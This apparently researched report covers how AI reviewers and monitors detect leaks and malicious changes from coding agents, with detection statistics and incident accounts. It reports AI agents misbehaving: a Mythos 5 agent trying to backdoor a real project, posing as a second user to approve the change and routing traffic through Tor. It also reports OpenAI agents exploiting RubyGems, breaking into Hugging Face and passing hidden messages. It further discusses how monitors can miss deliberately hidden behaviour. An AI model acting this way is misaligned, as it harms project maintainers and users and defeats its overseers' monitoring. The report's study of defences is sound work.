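Doutre and colleagues describe a later version with two stages. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates only the flagged changes. The stronger model can look up earlier commits, the rest of the code and the history of the author's account. On 690 test diffs, adding the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to zero. These figures imply that total errors fell from 18 to one, and since no false alarms remained, that last error was a harmful change the system missed. Datadog doesn't state how many of the 690 diffs were harmful, so the miss rate is unknown.

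Seventeen false alarms on at most 690 harmless changes is a rate of at least 2.5%, more than 80 times the earlier 0.03%. Both results can be right, since Datadog's test data includes harmless changes that look risky, and the team made the first stage more likely to flag changes because the second can overrule it. But the comparison shows that a false-positive rate depends heavily on the changes in the test. Even the final result of zero false alarms is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.4%, which would mean 40 false alarms a week at Datadog.

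A change that the first stage clears never reaches the second. The first model sometimes accepted web addresses that resembled Datadog's own, so the team added an ordinary program that extracts every domain from a change and compares each one with a list of lookalikes. This check is useful for leaks because the destination may be the only suspicious part of the code.

Datadog's reviewer has flagged penetration tests, bug bounty hunters, and real attacks, including one in February 2026. The company doesn't publish how many alarms were of each kind, so the reviewer's precision is unknown.

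Datadog has since extended the system to whole software packages, which are often much larger than pull requests. The second model now receives an outline of the package and opens the files it needs. This raised accuracy on malicious packages to 95.2%, from 94.1% when the model received the entire package, counting failed runs as errors. The updated system detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages. Doutre and colleagues call the false-positive rate low but give no number.

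They estimate the cost at 2.5 cents for a package of median size and about 7 cents for one larger than 90% of packages, assuming that only 5% reach the second stage. Datadog checks npm and PyPI every ten minutes for new versions of packages that it or its customers use. In May 2026, the system detected a malicious version of the package node-ipc within five minutes, and Datadog informed its customers less than 50 minutes after that version appeared.

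### OpenAI's monitor of its own agents

OpenAI's internal monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* reports that the monitor finishes its review within 30 minutes of a session's end and sends suspicious cases to people. An agent could send a stolen key outside the company before then, but if it wrote a leak into a source file, the monitor could find the leak before anyone merges the file.

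By March 2026, OpenAI's monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. It covered more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a security team can manage. Even if all of them had been false, the false-positive rate at this severity level would have been at most 0.005% of 20 million sessions. OpenAI doesn't report how many alerts were correct, and the count leaves out less severe ones. Most of the behaviour OpenAI describes is overeager.

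The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others that they hadn't. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of leaks the monitor missed. Suppose agents cause 100 leaks, 80 plain and 20 well hidden. If the monitor catches all the plain ones and none of the hidden ones, and employees notice ten of the plain ones, the monitor will have flagged every case that employees reported and 70 more, but still missed 20% of the leaks. Employees' reports can reveal a miss only if someone notices a leak that the monitor overlooked, and employees and the monitor are both likely to miss the best-hidden leaks.

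OpenAI says it can't confidently measure the miss rate in real traffic without more targeted tests. In a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, OpenAI's latest monitor made no errors, but the company says this task was easier than real use in several ways.

The absence of top-level alerts is also weaker evidence if the monitor runs on the same model as the agents or a closely related one. Such a monitor isn't a trusted monitor, so it might not report agents that were deliberately hiding something.

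### A scan of 120,000 public repositories

*MalTotal* reports in more detail what happened to each alarm. Its scanner looks for sensitive operations, such as sending data over a network, and works backward to collect the code that influences them. A language model then judges only these extracts. This method keeps related lines together, which Datadog's method of splitting by file can't guarantee. When the researchers gave the model whole files instead, the share of malicious Python packages it found fell from 96.9% to 91.2%.

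The scan covered 7.3 million files and cost about $338, less than a third of a cent per repository. Two security researchers independently reviewed all 1,553 flagged repositories, and a senior expert settled their disagreements.

| Result of the review | Repositories | Share of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as malicious | 564 | 36% |
| Openly described as security testing, research or malware collections | 487 | 31% |
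| Harmless | 502 | 32% |

About a third of the scanner's 1,553 alarms were false. It wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of the roughly 119,000 harmless repositories, assuming that nearly all the unflagged ones were harmless. These figures don't count the openly described testing tools as false alarms, because the scanner correctly detected attack code in them. A company interested only in hidden attacks would count them as false alarms, which would raise the false share to 64%.

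Precision was this high partly because the sample contained so much malware. The researchers chose repositories with suspicious patterns of popularity, and at least one in 213 was malicious. If a detector with the same 0.4% false-positive rate checked 10,000 pull requests, one of them harmful, it would raise about 42 false alarms. Even if it caught 90% of harmful changes, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

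Nobody reviewed the roughly 118,000 repositories that raised no alarm, so the scan doesn't provide a miss rate either. On a benchmark of known malware, the scanner missed between 3% and 12.5% of the malicious programs, depending on the programming language. The reviewers confirmed a repository as malicious only when the intent was undeniable, so some well-disguised attacks may be among the 502 they classified as harmless.

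### What harmless changes look like

Several studies of agents' pull requests show the kinds of harmless changes a detector has to let through. Most use AIDev, a public dataset that includes 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub. These pull requests date mainly from the first half of 2025, and newer agents may behave differently.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* found a hard-coded credential in 0.9% of agents' pull requests, but the rate varied widely by product. It was 0.5% for Codex and Cursor and 3.3% for Claude Code, though only about eight Claude Code pull requests had one. The study searched the added lines for text patterns, which can't distinguish a working key from a dummy one. A detector for deliberate leaks will therefore encounter many credentials that are careless mistakes or not secret at all.

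A mismatch between a code change and its description could be a warning sign, since whoever hides a leak has to leave it out of the description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch in 406 of 23,247 agents' pull requests, or 1.7%. Their automatic measure was unreliable, though. In 600 pull requests that people also judged, it found only 55% of the real mismatches, and 26% of the mismatches it reported were false.

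Most of these mismatches are unrelated to hidden code. Among 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions, the most common problem was a claim of work the agent hadn't done (45%). Only 22% left out significant changes, which is the kind of mismatch a hidden leak would produce. A reviewer that flagged only omissions would raise fewer false alarms, but it would still flag many agents that had just described their work badly.

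Legitimate security work causes a different problem, because it often involves the same passwords, tokens and logs as a leak. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and descriptions of agents' pull requests for security terms and found 2,598 candidates. Manual checks confirmed that only 1,293 were security-related, or 3.85% of all the agents' pull requests. These changed 30 files on average, compared with 15 for the others.

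At these rates, a company whose agents submit 10,000 pull requests a week would have to deal with the following, with some changes counted more than once:

| Type of change | Share of agents' pull requests | Number a week |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent hard-coded credential | 0.9% | 90 |
| Description that seriously mismatches the code | 1.7% | about 170 |
| Genuine security work | 3.85% | 385 |

None of these signs is rare enough to justify an alarm by itself if the company expects at most one deliberate leak a week. They may be useful in combination, for example when a change handles credentials but its description doesn't mention this.

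Hidden instructions to AI agents are much rarer, but most of those are harmless too. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly (2026) searched about 145 million issues, pull requests, comments and README files on GitHub for text that agents receive but GitHub doesn't display to people. Outside the README files, he confirmed 2,281 cases, about two-thirds of which were orchestration (instructions that coordinate agents' work). About one item in 3.3 million contained an attack, which implies about 44 attacks in total. Even a filter that flagged every hidden instruction and nothing else would flag dozens of harmless ones for each attack. Harmless use is also growing, with orchestration up fivefold in four months. Nakibly's count excludes planted instructions that people can see.

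### How often a person looks

A human may still review changes that pass the automatic checks, but public records of agents' work often show no human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted reviews in the AIDev data and compared agents' pull requests with people's in the same repositories. Their counts give the following shares.

| Recorded review | All agents' pull requests | Agents' in shared repositories | People's in shared repositories |
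|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| By at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

Agents' pull requests have a lower rate of human review in the first column, but much of the difference seems to come from the type of project. In repositories that agents and people share, both groups' pull requests received human reviews about equally often. Even when no review is recorded, a developer may have read the code before the agent submitted it. And a recorded human comment may not be an assessment of the code. About 35% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent or another automated tool.

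Human review has since become more common, at least by one measure. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for people's pull requests. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' work gets more independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

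The developer who started an agent knows its task and may notice an accidental leak when reviewing its changes. This review gives no protection if an attacker has taken over the developer's account.

Human reviewers may also be checking code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, the amount of code rose while the number of human review comments per line fell. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to criticise.

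Even a formal approval may involve less human attention than it appears to. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines the records of a financial technology start-up that began requiring review before merging. Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests under the new rule, compared with 2.7% before, a difference that could be due to chance. One engineer said that for his approvals, an agent read the change, he checked its findings, and he made the decision. If the agent misses a leak, a person who checks only its findings may miss it too, but the platform still records an ordinary human approval.

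## What known incidents show

Incident reports can show who or what first noticed a real attack, and whether they noticed it in time. Outsiders, not coding agents, carried out two attacks in 2025, but both attacks leaked secrets through small code changes that an agent could also have written.

### Two thefts of secrets in 2025

The March 2025 attack on the tj-actions component exposed secrets in the build logs of projects that used it. Lamb and colleagues write that the attacker moved all the component's version labels to the harmful change. A project that referred to a version by its label would therefore have run the new code without any change to its own files, so its developers had no diff to review.

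Someone reading the diff of tj-actions itself could have seen that the change contained a block of encoded text, had a misleading description and lacked a signature proving who made it. Datadog's AI reviewer listed all three signs when it classified the change as malicious. But all three also occur in harmless changes, and Lamb and colleagues think that even an organisation with protected branches and two reviewers for every change could easily have missed the attack.

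The leak in the August 2025 attack on Nx, a popular set of build tools, was easier to see. The change read the token that the project used to publish its packages and sent it to an outside web address, without disguising either step. Its description also included an instruction for the build server to skip the usual checks. The diff contained the token's name but not its value, so a taint tracker would have had a better chance of catching the leak than a secret scanner. Malicious versions of Nx then stole secrets and wallet data with the help of AI command-line tools. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, notes that Socket's AI scanner flagged these versions.

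Datadog's reviewer classified the Nx change as malicious too, but the test apparently took place after the attack, because one of the warning signs the reviewer listed was that the author's account could not currently be found on GitHub. A reviewer checking the change at the time might have seen an active account. Lamb and colleagues don't say who first noticed either attack or how quickly, only that affected organisations needed days or weeks to undo the damage. The verdicts are good evidence that both diffs contained enough information to raise an alarm, but they don't show whether it would have come in time.

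### An alarm that came too late

*When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes a later campaign whose targets included Datadog's own projects. A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, opened 16 pull requests and two issues and wrote eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March 2026.

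Two of the pull requests went to a Datadog tool that scans infrastructure files. A person reading either diff would have seen an encoded command where a file name should have been. But a faulty workflow (a set of steps that the build server runs automatically) could run the command as soon as the pull request arrived.

| Event on 27 February | First pull request | Second pull request |
|---|---|---|
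| Account opens the pull request | 5:26:25 | 5:44:30 |
| Build server runs the command | 17 seconds later (it fails) | 15 seconds later (it works) |
| Datadog's reviewer raises an alarm | 33 seconds later | about 18 minutes after the first alarm |
| Attacker adds a commit to the repository | never | 2 minutes 15 seconds later |

The first alarm came 16 seconds after the command had run and failed, so the alarm didn't stop it. The second attempt succeeded nearly 18 minutes after that alarm, which was enough time to switch off the workflow only if someone had been ready to find the fault and act at once. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first pull request.

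Restricted permissions limited the damage. The workflow could write to the repository, so the attacker was able to add a separate branch with a harmless commit. Datadog's rules for all its projects kept the attacker from changing the main branch or the version labels, and stopped automatic workflows from approving pull requests. Hamsen and colleagues confirmed that the attack exposed no secrets. Datadog had already been removing unused secrets from thousands of repositories and replacing permanent access tokens with short-lived ones limited to what a workflow needs.

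About two hours after the first pull request, the same account tried prompt injection on another Datadog project. It planted instructions in two issues, aimed at a workflow that uses Claude to assign new issues to teams. Claude detected the instructions and did not follow them. Hamsen and colleagues say the workflow couldn't have reached any sensitive secrets even if Claude had followed them. Limiting access in this way is a sensible precaution, given an estimate they cite that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5.

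The bot ran code on at least five of its seven targets, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers. The most serious case was Trivy, a security scanner from the company Aqua Security, where the bot stole an access token, took over the repository and deleted years of releases. The bot also ran code at Datadog, so the difference in harm probably came mostly from what that code could access.

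Datadog's workflow could have prevented both commands from running by waiting for the reviewer's verdict, which would have delayed each pull request by about half a minute. Waiting helps only against attacks the reviewer detects, whereas narrow permissions also limit the harm from attacks it misses.

### Accidental leaks in plain view

Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that security researchers at Glow Labs found the screenshots in more than 900 public repositories, posted by developers at over 300 organisations. The screenshots included customer billing records and unreleased features. No attacker was involved in the leak, which the researchers named PixelLeak.

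The agents were trying to help developers who had asked them to prove that a change to a program's user interface worked. The natural proof was a screenshot in the pull request, but GitHub accepts those uploads only through a web browser, and the agents worked from the command line. Some therefore put the images in a public repository. Glow Labs reproduced this with Claude Code on a test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent couldn't attach the screenshots, reasoned that they had to go somewhere else, and created a public repository for them.

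The diff contained no leak. The agents published the images so that reviewers could see them, and a reviewer may well have looked at the leaked data without noticing that it was public. A secret scanner wouldn't have helped, since it searches text. The only thing wrong was the destination. A monitor could have checked that when the agent created the repository or uploaded the images, as Claude Code's auto mode now tries to do for pushed code.

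Companies also had trouble seeing the leak because, in 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent on a developer's laptop had put billing records in the developer's personal account, outside the part of GitHub that the security team watched. The records were still online when Glow Labs contacted the company. Glow Labs began warning companies on 9 September 2026.

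The mistake also spread between agents. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, it was the agent that had found the tool.

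A second kind of accidental leak came from the permission prompts meant to keep agents safe. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords and keys for remote logins. The secrets were in commands that users had told Claude Code not to ask about again.

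When a user permanently approves a command, Claude Code saves its exact text in a settings file inside the project, according to Lakera, an AI security company. If the command includes a password, the password becomes public when the developer publishes that file with the rest of the project. A reviewer could see the password in plain text in the diff, but only by checking a settings file unrelated to the feature under review.

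Lakera looked for the same problem in published packages after a LinkedIn user, Kirill Efimov, mentioned seeing these files there. bdtechtalks reports in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* that, of roughly 46,500 npm packages, 428 contained the settings file, and 33 of those files held working credentials. That is about one file in 13 and fewer than one package in 1,000.

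According to the same article, secret scanners often miss these leaks because the credential sits inside a saved command. This explanation is more convincing for database passwords than for keys with a fixed format, which a scanner should still recognise if it reads the file. Now that researchers have identified the file, a company can search for it or block it from being published.

Neither leak was hidden, yet it took outside researchers, searching public sites for one particular pattern, to show how widespread each had become.

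### The Mythos 5 test

Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, tried to insert a backdoor into a real project. A backdoor is hidden code that gives an outsider access to a system. It isn't a data leak, although whoever controls it may later use it to steal data. The attempt is still useful evidence because it shows how a deliberately misleading change from an AI agent was discovered.

AISI's *Incident Report* is the primary account of what happened in July 2026, when the institute was testing whether AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. The institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It later found that, across 122 runs, agents had taken 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations or otherwise went beyond the limits of the test. Seventeen came from Mythos 5. In the most serious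 case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public project unrelated to the test.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a malicious pull request that looked useful because it included a working bug fix. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student, warned the project's maintainer that it contained malware. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent responded by altering the code and arguing with him. It then used a second account, posing as a user of the software, to say that it had reviewed the change and approved of it.

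Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. The maintainer then closed the pull request for security reasons. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to the institute's timeline, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes and found the pull request. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked. The agent used Tor to get round GitHub's restrictions, and the same pull request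 sent over an ordinary connection might not have triggered the alarm.

AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Demir was not required to read the change, and in most companies' private repositories, an outsider couldn't have seen it.

Reading the agent's reasoning might not have exposed the attack either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the institute recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 often justified its attack with poor arguments that the targets weren't real. It warns that such arguments can make harmful behaviour harder for a monitor to recognise.

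### Secrets hidden in merged code

None of the incident reports discussed here describes an agent that deliberately hid secrets in code that a project then merged. The Mythos 5 agent hid harmful code, but the code wasn't a secret and the maintainer rejected it. In the 2025 case Ganesan described, an agent put private material in a public pull request, but it was following text planted by an attacker. Several other incidents from 2026 are partly similar, because stolen or collected data ended up in public places meant for software.

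One known incident began on 5 May 2026, when suspicious packages appeared on RubyGems, a public library for the Ruby programming language. Eight days later, *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026) reported that more than 100 packages seemed to be involved and that they held data copied from British councils' websites. Four months after that, three independent researchers attributed the campaign to OpenAI's agents, according to *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems* (Johnson, 2026). By then they had counted thousands of packages.

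OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but called the activity benign because the agents were retrieving public information. The researchers' evidence makes that description look incomplete, because the agents had also tried to exploit a flaw that could have given them other users' access keys. It is unclear whether they succeeded. OpenAI says it hasn't been able to verify this. Either way, the council data was public and the packages were the agents' own, so this isn't a case of secrets hidden in someone else's project.

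The agents did little to conceal themselves. They used file names such as "evil.rb", and 15 packages listed "oai" as their author. These labels helped the researchers connect the packages with OpenAI. If the agents had chosen ordinary names, the researchers might have taken longer to make that connection or missed it.

In July, an agent system broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and says the company detected the intrusion largely with AI. The security firm HiddenLayer found two public repositories where the agent had left its working material, including stolen files that were mostly intact. The firm catalogued 544 items. The agent had put secrets in these repositories, but it used them as storage and hadn't tried to get anyone to merge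 the material.

People can misuse package libraries in the same way. *RubyGems supply chain attack* describes 14 packages, uploaded within six and a half hours in June 2026, that contained the complete contents of a password vault. A malicious browser extension had stolen the data. Such a package contains no malware, so a scanner that checks only whether a package would harm its users could pass it.

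### Leaks that nobody reports

A list of incidents includes only leaks that someone found and made public, so the leaks on it are easier to notice than leaks in general. Even a list of every public incident would therefore be a poor guide to how often hidden leaks occur.

Suppose a thorough search of public reports found no case of an agent hiding secrets in merged code. What this would rule out depends on how likely such a leak is to become known. If each leak independently has a probability $d$ of reaching the public record, the probability that $n$ leaks produce no report at all is

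$$(1-d)^n$$

An empty list is strong evidence against any number of leaks large enough to make this probability less than 5%.

| Chance that a hidden leak becomes public | Number of leaks that an empty list would rule out |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 or more |
| 10% | 29 or more |
| 1% | 299 or more |
| 0.1% | 2,995 or more |

Nobody knows which row is right. The theory of steganography suggests that the chance of detection could be very low for well-disguised data, while nearly all clumsy attempts might be detected.

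What known incidents show depends partly on how often anyone examines code changes. Hyrax (2026) cites a sample of 6,480 pull requests from the 300 most active public repositories, in which 73% reached the main branch without meaningful scrutiny from a person or a bot. This is far higher than the share of recent agent pull requests without a recorded human review, perhaps because a recorded review doesn't always count as meaningful. If the 73% figure is roughly right, the Mythos 5 attempt was unusual because a stranger examined it closely.

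The record of known incidents also underrepresents leaks that take a long time to discover. Datadog's alarm took half a minute, but the RubyGems campaign went unattributed for four months. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other hidden messages for months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed it. A leak from late 2026 that takes a year to discover can't be on any list yet, so the average delay among known recent cases is shorter than the true average.

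Disclosure is also selective. Glow Labs didn't name the organisations whose screenshots it found, and many companies would have no reason to announce a leak that only they knew about. Several of the accounts come from security vendors, which are more likely to publish attacks their tools caught than ones their tools missed.

Searching old records can find some of the missing cases. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour that it had overlooked, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A company could do the same with its merged pull requests whenever researchers describe a new kind of leak, provided it had kept the original diffs and the agents' logs. The search would still find only leaks of a kind that someone has already recognised.
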